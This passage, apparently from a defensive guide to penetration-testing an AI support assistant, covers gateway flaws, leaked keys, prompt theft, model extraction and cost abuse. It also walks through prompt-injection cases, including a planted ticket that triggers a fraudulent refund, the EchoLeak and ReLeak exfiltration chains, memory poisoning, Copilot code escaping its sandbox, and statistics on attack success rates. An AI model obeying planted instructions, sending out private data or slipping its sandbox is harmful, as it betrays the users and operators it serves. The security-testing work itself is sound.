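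The same method could turn the support assistant's reply about delivery times into a £500 refund. Testing the model for prompt injection wouldn't reveal this, because the model would have answered correctly.

On 13 October 2026, the security company Check Point published details of two more LiteLLM flaws. The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing authorisation check on a function that changes the gateway's configuration. *CVE-2026-35029 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), confirms that any logged-in user could call the function. By calling it, a user with read-only access could read files on the server, replace the administrator's password and make the gateway download and run code.

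The second, CVE-2026-59823, was a case of server-side request forgery in which the attacker wanted the request to leave the private network.

1. A user with a valid gateway key sends a request that names the attacker's server as its destination.
2. The gateway doesn't check the address.
3. It attaches the organisation's provider key, as it would for a real provider.
4. The attacker's server receives the request and reads the key.

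The two flaws have severity scores of 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. The lower score understates the risk to an operator whose provider key has no spending limit. Check Point notes that such a key gives direct, billable access with no further login.

Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* reports that LiteLLM had fixed both flaws months before Check Point's publication, the first in version 1.83.0 and the second in 1.83.9, released on 17 April. Operators who update regularly were safe from both flaws by October. But other products include LiteLLM, so testers need to look for copies the operator never knowingly installed.

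A third flaw, CVE-2026-42271 in the LiteLLM gateway, shows why testers should check versions early. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that two functions for trying out an MCP server (a program that offers tools to models) accepted a command from the user and ran it on the gateway. They required a valid key but didn't check the user's role. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then found that a separate flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses, could remove the need for a key.

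To test a gateway for such flaws, a tester needs an isolated copy, dummy provider keys and an account with the lowest role. The tester calls every administrative function from that account, and any change that takes effect is a failure. The tester then tries to make the gateway send a request to a server the tester controls. The gateway fails if the server receives a connection, and the finding is more serious if the connection includes a dummy key.

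### Keys and logs

An API key can also leak without any flaw in the gateway. In 2025, an employee of the AI company xAI left a key in a public code repository. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, which sells leak detection, warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

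Testers can also search web pages for exposed keys and passwords. Truffle Security found 11,908 working keys and passwords in an archive of web pages from December 2024, according to ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found in a popular AI training*. Developers had written them into code that every visitor's browser downloads.

Testers search the chat page's code, the repositories with their full history, configuration files and logs for exposed API keys. They also rehearse a leak by reporting a test key as stolen and timing how long it takes to stop working. If the key still works the next morning, the operator fails the test, even if the key had been well hidden.

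Testers should check that logs hide sensitive data and keep the details an investigator would need after a theft. The tester sends a prompt from shop A containing an invented phrase and a fake key, then searches the gateway's logs using ordinary staff accounts. The key should be masked, and shop B's staff shouldn't be able to find the phrase. The logs should still record who sent the request, when, and what it cost.

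### What happens to a prompt after it leaves

Some operators send prompts through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many companies that host models. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested what happens to the text by planting addresses and credentials in prompts. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes him as saying that these "would never be used by legitimate systems", so any attempt to use one meant that someone had seen the prompt.

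From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts containing these decoys. Each decoy went to one provider in one request, according to an Ars Technica report cited in UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. So when a decoy was used, the team knew which route had leaked it.

Moore found signs that attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers. The attackers took hundreds of Amazon cloud keys, tried some within hours and used them in tens of thousands of API calls. Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that a provider had rejected before they reached a model, so Moore concluded that someone was copying data at the point of entry.

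He also sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers. Only the decoys sent through some resellers were later used, which suggested that those resellers had logged the prompts and passed them on. Some requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, under which a provider promises not to store them. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory still visited the secret web addresses in about two thirds of the requests to its models that carried this or a similar setting.

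The stolen keys are stronger evidence than the visits, because software may open a link automatically while processing a request, without storing the prompt or showing it to anyone. But *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that some links in zero-retention requests were visited several days later, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to retain data. The experiment doesn't show how common leaks are among all AI providers, since most of its findings concern particular routes and hosts. Dragos also sells security services.

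OpenRouter said that nobody had broken into its own systems. It removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them.

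All three companies disclosed incidents, and ENTER.CO summarises their explanations. Together AI said a coding agent had exposed a credential, which let an outsider download stored prompts. Phala reported an attack on a server that processed requests. Novita had mistakenly sent some requests to another company's API for more than five months.

An operator can repeat the method on a small scale by sending each provider a test prompt with its own decoy key and watching for any use of it. A provider fails the test if its key is used even once. An unused key is weaker evidence that the provider is safe, because a thief may ignore the key or wait to use it. The operator can also paste a fake key into a test ticket and check that the software removes it before the prompt leaves the network.

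### The inference server

An inference server normally needs to accept requests only from the operator's own software. To check whether it accepts others, a tester requests its list of models without logging in, first from the internet and then from another machine on the private network. If the server returns the list, the tester sends a harmless prompt. If the model answers, anyone with the same network access can use it. The tester also checks, on a copy of the server, whether it would accept a command to load or delete a model.

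Intruder, which sells tools for finding exposed systems, ran a similar test in 2026. Marr explains in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that the team chose its targets from certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The team picked names that began with "ai" or "llm" or were associated with popular AI tools. It found just over two million hosts with about one million exposed services.

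| Software | Servers reachable | Without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, which runs models | Over 5,200 | 1,652 (about 31%) |
| Flowise, which builds agents | Over 2,650 | 92 (about 3%) |
| Langflow, which builds agents | Over 300 | 25 (about 8%) |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | Over 12,000 | 24 (0.2%) |

The team tested the Ollama servers by sending "Hello" to those that listed a model. Some replies introduced an assistant for health problems, and one described a system connected to cloud management tools. The team went no further for ethical reasons. It also counted 518 models that forwarded requests to well-known commercial models, which a stranger could have used at the owner's expense.

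The 31% rate doesn't apply to model servers in general, because the sample leaves out servers on private networks and those whose names gave no hint of AI. Marr calls the sample "merely a slice". Some of the open servers may also have been decoys run by security researchers. Marr cites Cisco's 18% rate from September 2025 as evidence that the problem is growing, but the difference could come from how each team chose its servers. Rates in the table range from 0.2% to 31%, which suggests that they depend heavily on the software, perhaps because some products leave logins off by default.

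Attackers run the same check. From 28 December 2025, two internet addresses sent bland questions to more than 70 model endpoints in over 80,000 sessions across eleven days, according to Enterprise Security Tech. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) reports finding that question repeatedly in the logs of his decoy server. He thinks the senders want to use open models, not necessarily to break into them. An operator who finds such a question in the logs of a private server should first find out how the sender reached the server.

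### Running up the bill

A person with a valid key can do harm without exploiting any software flaw. Permiso, a security company, tested this in 2024 by deliberately leaking a key to its own Amazon account. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that strangers tried the key within minutes. About 40 days later they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days, mostly to run a sexual role-play service. Amazon objected that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice.

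One decoy account can't show how common this abuse is, and the models involved are now old, but it continues. Okta, which sells login software, lists three recent losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000 from stolen AI access. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers also ran their own AI workloads through its decoy servers.

Testers need to check limits on requests, tokens and spending separately. Suppose the support assistant allows each account 20 requests a minute, or 28,800 a day, and the model costs £2 per million tokens. An attacker with one account can run up a bill of £28.80 a day at 500 tokens a request, or £5,760 a day at 100,000 tokens a request.

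Providers limit both requests and tokens because a user can consume many tokens in a few requests. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a free service that allows 14,400 requests and about a million tokens a day. Someone who sends 10,000 tokens per request reaches the token limit after about 100 requests.

A spending limit can also fail if the gateway records the cost only after a reply arrives. Suppose the limit is £10, an account has spent £9.90, and an attacker sends 100 requests at once, each costing 20p. All 100 may pass the check before the gateway records any of them, which would bring the total to £29.90. A tester can set a very low limit on a copy of the gateway, send simultaneous requests and measure the overspend.

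Shared budgets need their own test. LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* introduced a budget that can cover a group of models. If both shops draw on it, an attacker at A can use up the money and leave B's shoppers without an assistant. The tester exhausts A's allowance and checks that B still gets answers. The same release lets operators carry unused money into the next period, so after a day with no spending, a £50 daily budget could permit a loss of £100.

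### Copying a model by asking it questions

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to copy its behaviour or calculate some of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. To copy behaviour, the attacker sends many questions, each of which can look like a customer's, and trains another model on the answers.

Parameters are easiest to recover from a very simple model. Suppose a model scores refund requests as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ and x₂ describe the request and w₁, w₂ and b are secret. An attacker who can choose the inputs needs three queries to recover the secret values. The input (0, 0) returns 2, so b is 2. The input (1, 0) returns 5, so w₁ is 3. The input (0, 1) returns 9, so w₂ is 7.

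A language model has billions of parameters and can't be solved this way, but its last step has a similar weakness. The model computes a list h of d numbers and multiplies it by a table W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h

Suppose there are 50,000 tokens and d is 4,096. Each answer contains 50,000 scores, but they depend on only 4,096 numbers. If an attacker collects the full scores from 5,000 varied prompts, at most 4,096 of those lists will be independent, meaning that none of them can be produced by adding up multiples of the others. The attacker can find d by counting the independent lists, and can also use the lists to recover W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates, but not the layers before it.

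This calculation requires the scores, so testers check whether the API returns any that the chat window doesn't need. An API that returns only text reveals much less, but an attacker can still use its answers to copy the model's behaviour. To check whether such copying would be detected, testers send a long series of systematic questions from one account, then spread the same series over several. If only the single-account test triggers alerts, an attacker could avoid them by opening more accounts.

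## How are the tools and systems connected to a model tested?

The support assistant can issue refunds that shoppers can't issue themselves. If a shopper's text can steer the model, that shopper can use the assistant's permission without breaking into anything. Testers therefore check what each connected system does with the resulting request, as well as how the model replies.

### From a hostile ticket to a refund

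Suppose an attacker buys a £40 toaster from shop A as order 7731, and it arrives in perfect condition. She opens a ticket about broken kettles and writes in it, as if it were staff policy, that any refund for a broken kettle must also cover order 7731. A week later, an honest shopper asks for a refund on a broken kettle, order 5120.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The import program stores the ticket | Keeping shoppers' tickets out of the material used to answer other shoppers |
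| 2 | The honest shopper's question retrieves the ticket | A filter that admits only staff pages and her own tickets |
| 3 | The software adds the ticket to the prompt | A classifier that looks for planted instructions |
| 4 | The model requests refunds for orders 5120 and 7731 | The model's own resistance to planted instructions |
| 5 | The assistant's software passes on both requests | A check that each order belongs to the logged-in shopper |
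| 6 | The refund tool receives them | A check against the returns record, which shows no damage to the toaster |
| 7 | A member of staff reviews them | A screen that shows who owns each order |
| 8 | The payment service pays the attacker £40 | A day's delay, and an alert when one conversation refunds two customers |

The classifier and the model must both recognise hostile text, which an attacker can reword until they miss it. The ownership check works regardless of the ticket's wording, because order 7731 doesn't belong to the honest shopper.

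The ownership check needs to take the shopper's identity from her login token. If the assistant sends every request under one all-purpose login and lets the model fill in the customer's name, the refund tool can't verify on whose authority a request is made. The returns record is still necessary because the attacker could pass the ownership check by asking for a refund on the toaster in her own conversation.

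Testers need to check each control separately. If the filter blocks the marked ticket at step 2, they can paste the ticket's text into the prompt on a copy of the system and see whether the later controls work.

### Four layers of an agent

OWASP divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers.

| Layer | What testers examine | A failure at the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Prompt injection, hijacked goals, deceptive reasoning | The model rejects a false claim in the first message but accepts it by the tenth |
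| Tool execution | Skipped checks, unauthorised calls, altered parameters | The refund tool accepts an order number from shop B |
| Infrastructure | Gateway controls, exposed credentials, key management, logs | The assistant's login can delete log entries |
| Communication between agents | Altered messages, false identities, misplaced trust | A payment agent obeys a message that falsely claims to come from a fraud-checking agent |

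The last layer applies only if the operator splits the work among several agents. The infrastructure layer overlaps with the tests of gateways and keys described earlier. For the reasoning layer, OWASP recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because an attack that fails in one message may succeed gradually over a conversation.

OWASP suggests that checking downstream effects is usually a more effective way to tell whether an attack succeeded than scanning the model's output. For example, an assistant's reply might report a refund that was never made or omit one that was, so the payment record is better evidence than the reply.

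OWASP ranks findings by how much the agent can do by itself, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. By the last criterion, a refund that staff can cancel within a day is less serious than an email that sends a shopper's address to a stranger.

### Calling the tool without the model

When an attack through the chat window fails to obtain a refund, the model may not have requested it, or the tool may have rejected the request. If the model didn't request it, a newer model or a better-worded ticket could still lead to a request. OWASP therefore advises testers to send their own calls directly to the layer that controls access to the tools.

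Testers first confirm that the refund tool handles a normal request correctly, because otherwise they might mistake a broken connection for a successful defence. Their next calls use invented orders and a dummy payment account. The operator's policy requires staff approval when refunds on an order total more than £50.

| Call made as a test shopper at A | Correct result |
|---|---|
| £40 for her own damaged £40 kettle | Paid |
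| The same request again | Refused |
| £400 for a second damaged £40 kettle | Refused |
| £40 for another test shopper's damaged kettle | Refused |
| £40 for a damaged kettle bought from B | Refused |
| Two refunds of £45 for her own damaged £90 mixer | Held for approval once the total passes £50 |
| £40 for a damaged kettle, with no shopper's identity attached | Refused |

Suppose the £50 limit appears only in the system prompt. The refund tool never reads the system prompt, so a direct call for £90 goes through. OWASP notes that a control found only in the system prompt isn't enforced against injection. The model processes the limit along with everything else in the prompt, including the attacker's ticket, so the ticket can lead it to ignore the limit.

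The model may occasionally ignore the instruction, but code that compares the amount with £50 gives the same result every time. The instruction is still useful because it saves staff from dealing with requests that the tool would hold or reject anyway.

### Akamai's review of 300 MCP servers

Many agents reach their tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. The protocol lets developers decide how a server checks its clients, where it keeps credentials and what rights it has in the database it connects to. In October 2026, Akamai, which sells web and API security, described a review of these choices in about 300 official MCP servers. Its researchers built an automated, AI-supported tool to replicate and analyse the servers, and published flaws in three of them.

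| Server | Flaw | What an attacker could do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris, up to version 0.6 | The database name entered the SQL command unchecked | Add commands of their own | Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025 |
| Apache Pinot, up to version 1.1.0 | No login over HTTP, and a query check that looked only for the word SELECT at the start | Read any table | Its developer, StarTree, added an optional login in October 2025, but the weak query check remained |
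| Alibaba RDS, all versions | No login for a tool that searches a vector index | Read table names and other details of the database's structure | Alibaba decided not to fix it |

Akamai says the Pinot flaws can allow a full takeover of the database, but its technical description only demonstrates reading tables.

The Doris server had the most safeguards of the three. It verified each user's login token, assigned a clearance level and checked queries before running them. But its query function took five parameters, and the server didn't check the one that held the database name. It put this name at the front of the SQL command. Its query checker then examined only the first part of the command, so an attacker could add further commands after that part. A tester who varied only the query would have missed the flaw.

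Akamai reports flaws in three of 300 servers, or 1%, which is best read as a minimum. It doesn't report how many flaws its tool missed, how it checked the tool's warnings or what it found in the other servers. Akamai calls the three representative of a broader problem, which may be true, but it gives no figures for the rest to support this. The count also doesn't cover servers that operators write for themselves.

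An operator can apply the same method to a single server. Testers connect to a copy of the server without logging in, list its tools, and add harmless punctuation to every tool parameter. They also check that the server's database login has no more rights than the tools need.

### Is the main risk access, or prompt injection?

Missing logins and SQL injection are much older than language models, and Van Tuyl (2026) argues in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* that most of the risk in companies' AI systems comes from such familiar failures. Few companies build their own models. Most connect someone else's model to email, documents, customer records and cloud services, and each connection tends to need another token or service account. An attacker takes over one identity, finds out what it can reach, steals another token and uses it to get into the next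 system.

Van Tuyl's example is the Salesloft Drift incident. Attackers entered one environment, obtained credentials and stole OAuth tokens, which let one service act in another on a user's behalf. They used the tokens to reach other systems, so the chatbot's access mattered more than anything typed into it. Van Tuyl therefore starts by asking what identity the AI system has, what it can read and do, and what happens if someone abuses that access.

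Poorly set permissions can do harm even without an attacker. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant uses only data that the employee already has permission to view, but outdated sharing settings and overly broad groups can give employees access to far more than anyone intended. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* quotes Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, who says he has seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it. He says permission systems relied on people giving up when a search became tedious, which agents don't do. He compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to "a game of Whac-a-Mole" and has more confidence in detecting misuse quickly.

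Van Tuyl is a vice president at SpecterOps, which sells this kind of testing, and he gives no counts from its work to support the word "most". He also accepts that prompt injection is new, compares it to social engineering, and warns that the same attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

The opposing view is that prompt injection can't be treated as a detail. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C expects some risk of prompt injection to remain whatever product a company buys. He says operators of a model with tools should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model. Tightening permissions can't eliminate that risk, because an assistant needs some permissions to be useful and an injection can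 misuse them.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an email from outside a company could make Copilot send out this material, even if the recipient did not click on anything. Ravia (2025) explains the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

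1. The attacker sends a long email with sections on several common workplace subjects, so that a question about any of them is likely to retrieve it.
2. The email addresses its instructions to the human recipient and never mentions AI. Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
3. The employee asks Copilot about one of the subjects. Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instruction to put the most sensitive information it can find into a web address.
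4. Copilot's software normally removes links to outside sites, but it misses one way of writing them. The address is presented as an image, so the browser tries to fetch it automatically.
5. The browser accepts images only from approved sites. One of these is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and it carries the data to the attacker's server.

The attacker didn't need a stolen password, and Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. A review confirming that every permission was correct would have missed the attack, and Ravia knew of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent it. This suggests that access is only part of the problem. Still, narrower permissions would have left the attacker less to steal, and the last two steps relied on web flaws that an ordinary penetration tester would understand.

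Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers. Aim sold guardrails against this kind of attack, so it had an interest in presenting EchoLeak as a new class of threat, but Microsoft's rating supports the view that the flaw was serious.

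The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, later found three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. Simonovich (2026) published the findings in *ReLeak* in December 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the routes. In the first, Bing fetched an image address containing the stolen data. In the second, Copilot created a document containing such an address, and a Microsoft background service visited it. In the third, code that Copilot ran got past the network restrictions on its sandbox, the isolated space meant to contain the code.

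Microsoft patched all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement.

Microsoft had closed the routes EchoLeak used to send data out, but attackers could still get instructions in by email and needed only to find new routes out. This supports David C's view that prompt injection will persist. It also supports Van Tuyl's advice on what to test, since each known route had a fix that didn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

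*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), a blog post about Ravia's article, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The support assistant has all three, as did Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows an attacker's logs containing support tickets and wiki pages that Rovo leaked despite the customer's restrictions on web search.

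Testers can look for ways for data to leave the system without first devising a successful prompt injection. On a copy of the system, they directly tell the assistant to send a made-up phrase to a server they control. They try links, images, documents, emails and any other route the assistant has. If the phrase arrives, any attacker who manages to steer the model could use the same route to send out data.

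### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Some assistants save notes from one conversation for use in the next. An attacker who can write to this memory needs the hostile document only once. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions an attack, ZombieAgent, that could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that another attack, CoSnitch, had poisoned Copilot's memory. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

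To test the support assistant's memory, a tester plants a marked ticket containing an instruction for the assistant to remember to end its replies with an invented word. After the assistant reads the ticket, the tester deletes the ticket, logs out, changes the test shopper's password and starts a new conversation. If the word appears, the instruction has survived in memory. Changing the password does not prevent this, because an attacker can plant the instruction without knowing the password.

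The tester then looks for the word in conversations with other test shoppers at both stores. If it appears at store B, one ticket has affected two tenants. Finally, the operator's staff try to find and delete the stored note. They will struggle to find related notes if the assistant doesn't record which document each note came from.

### Approval by tired reviewers

An approval step that works in a demonstration can fail when reviewers are busy. OWASP advises testers to check whether urgency, confusion or fatigue can lead reviewers to approve requests they would normally reject, but gives no figure for how often this happens. Suppose a reviewer misses one in ten improper refund requests and an attacker triggers 20 of them. If the reviewer's decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The true figure could be lower, because a reviewer who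 catches one might check the rest more carefully.

With the operator's agreement, testers can mix ten improper refunds for invented orders into a normal day's 200 requests, half in the morning and half near the end of a shift. If reviewers catch fewer of the later ones, that suggests fatigue, although ten cases are too few to measure it well.

The approval screen also needs testing. If it shows only the model's summary, the attacker's ticket may have influenced what the reviewer reads. The amount, the order's owner and the record of damage should come directly from the order database. Testers can change the amount after a reviewer has approved it, and the refund tool should then refuse to pay. They also list the actions that need no approval. In the ReLeak attacks, for example, Copilot sent data out without asking the victim.

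### Can defenders reconstruct the attack?

After a successful test, the testers can give the logs to staff who took no part and ask them to identify the text that started the attack, the actions it caused and any data that left the system. Van Tuyl recommends logging inputs and outputs carefully, but several attacks show that a record of the visible conversation isn't enough.

The EchoLeak email included an instruction that Copilot never refer to it, so an employee who checked the answer's sources wouldn't have found it. An investigator would have needed a separate record of what the search retrieved. In Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, the victim clicked a link that started a conversation between Copilot and the attacker's server. The Hacker News explains that the server sent its real instructions later, so the first prompt didn't reveal what the attacker had taken.

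The customer may also be unable to get some of the evidence. ShadowLeak used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from the user's inbox. The request left from the service's own systems, so the customer's browser and device records might not show it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. A customer who uses a hosted agent needs to ask for the provider's logs before an incident and check that they arrive.

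OWASP also advises testers to verify that an agent under attack can't suppress or alter its logs. Working on a copy, they can use the assistant's login to try to delete one marked entry, which should fail. For the toaster refund, the log should connect the payment to the tool call, the conversation and the retrieved ticket. Without the ticket, it would show only that the honest shopper's conversation led to a refund on order 7731, and an investigator might suspect her.

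## How are results measured when the same attack works only sometimes?

If the refund tool never checks who owns an order, a direct call for another shopper's refund succeeds every time. One success proves the flaw exists, and a few repeated calls can confirm the repair. A planted ticket is less predictable because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the assistant may follow the ticket's instructions in one conversation and ignore them in the next.

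*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the reliability of a single run by collecting 20 replies to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, while varying the random settings. A single reply agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts. Using three replies per prompt raised the agreement to 95%. OWASP asks testers to report how often a finding recurs instead of a single pass or fail.

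### What an attack success rate counts

*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, calculates the attack success rate as the share of all attempts that succeed, so 6 successes in 200 attempts give 3%. Other researchers calculate the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attempts works.

Comparing one attack's success over many tries with another's success on a single try can make a weak attack look strong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request and another scored 31% with one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. In the paper's own experiment on an older model, sending each plain request 50 times succeeded at least once for 83% of requests. The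 best of 17 specialised methods had scored 88% in another study, although with a different grader.

A rate for the support assistant therefore needs a record of the conditions behind it.

| What to fix | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version that answered, as well as the name requested | The provider may point the same name at a new version |
| Settings | System prompt, filters, degree of randomness | Each can change how often the model obeys a ticket |
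| Tools and permissions | Refund tool on, £50 approval limit in force | A steered model can do only what its tools allow |
| Attempt budget | 20 ticket wordings, 10 runs each, no rewriting | More tries give more chances to succeed |
| Test for success | The payment record shows a refund that nobody owed | A looser test counts more successes |

OWASP advises testers to match the live system's configuration. The attacks also need to represent the harm being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden political prompts from a published test set and judged that an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them.

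### Many attempts, and no successes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker who can open k = 100 tickets has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

By the same reasoning, a test in which every attack fails can't rule out a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The true rate could still be about 3% after 100 failed attempts, or about 1% after 300. An attacker with 100 attempts might therefore have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once against an assistant that passed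 all 300 runs.

Published intervals can be slightly wider than the rule of three gives. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports no successes in 144 runs for one attack, with an interval reaching 2.60%, whereas the rule gives 3/144, or about 2.1%. Most of the difference is because the paper uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

### When attempts resemble each other

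Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Suppose one ticket wording in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who tries a hundred randomly chosen wordings has about a 63% chance of success, but one who repeats a single randomly chosen wording a hundred times has a 1% chance.

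*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US agency NIST, describes an experiment in which testers tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on one attempt, and repeating each attack 25 times raised the average to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks were evidently much harder to trigger than others.

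Repetition also makes clean results look stronger than they are. If 300 clean runs consist of ten tickets repeated 30 times each, and each ticket either always works or never does, the testers have made only ten observations. The upper bound on the share of wordings that work is then 26%, not 1%. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals leave out this variation between prompts. Testers learn more from 300 different tickets, though they still need some repeats to see how consistent each one is.

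Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for the variation by giving each harmful request its own success probability. They estimate how those probabilities are spread, then predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in N attempts from the share S that did so in n:

predicted share = 1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

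The estimated number α describes how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts. If 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. In their experiments, the prediction was off by less than two percentage points on average, against 12 for a simpler method. But *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that the assumed spread of success rates did not fit its own data, in which some requests succeeded almost every time and many others rarely did. Such a forecast can help plan a test, but it can't replace the extra attempts when the possible harm is serious.

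### Did the second round really go worse?

Suppose testers make 200 attempts against the support assistant and 4 succeed. After an update they make another 200, and 10 succeed. The success rate has risen from 2% to 5%, which looks like a serious decline in security.

If the update had changed nothing, each of the 14 successes would have been equally likely to fall in either round, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 17% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. That is well above the usual 5% threshold, so the testers can't rule out chance, but they also can't conclude that the update was harmless. If the true rates are 2% and 5%, they would need about 650 attempts in each round for an 80% chance of a significant result, and about 850 for a 90% chance.

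Using the same cases in both rounds can make a difference easier to detect. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) pairs its runs by task and applies McNemar's exact test, which considers only the cases whose result changed. Suppose the testers run the same 200 tickets once in each round, and the attack works on four tickets in the first round and on those four plus six others in the second. All six changes are in the same direction, which would happen by chance 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%, of the time. That result is significant even though the totals are still 4 and 10. Testers need to choose the method before they see the results, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

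### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Running the same tickets more times reduces uncertainty only about how often those tickets succeed. A real attacker can read the assistant's reply, rewrite the ticket and try again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed sets of attacks or attackers with little computing power. The researchers mostly kept the original tests but let attackers adapt to each defence, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 participants. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most defences. For two of them, the rate rose from as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks to above 95%.

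The researchers checked the successes by hand, so faulty grading probably doesn't explain them. They deliberately gave the attackers large resources, and some methods had access that a shopper would lack. The result is strong evidence against relying on a near-zero score from a fixed test, but it doesn't estimate how often a casual attacker would succeed.

CAISI found a similar gap in a smaller experiment with an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. Scoring an attack on the same tasks used to develop it would make it look more effective than it was.

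An adaptive test needs a limit on attempts. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, while the fixed attacker cannot revise its attack. An operator can run both kinds of test. Fixed attacks make it easier to compare one round of testing with the next, and adaptive attacks give a better idea of what a determined person could achieve.

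### A competition with 272,000 attempts

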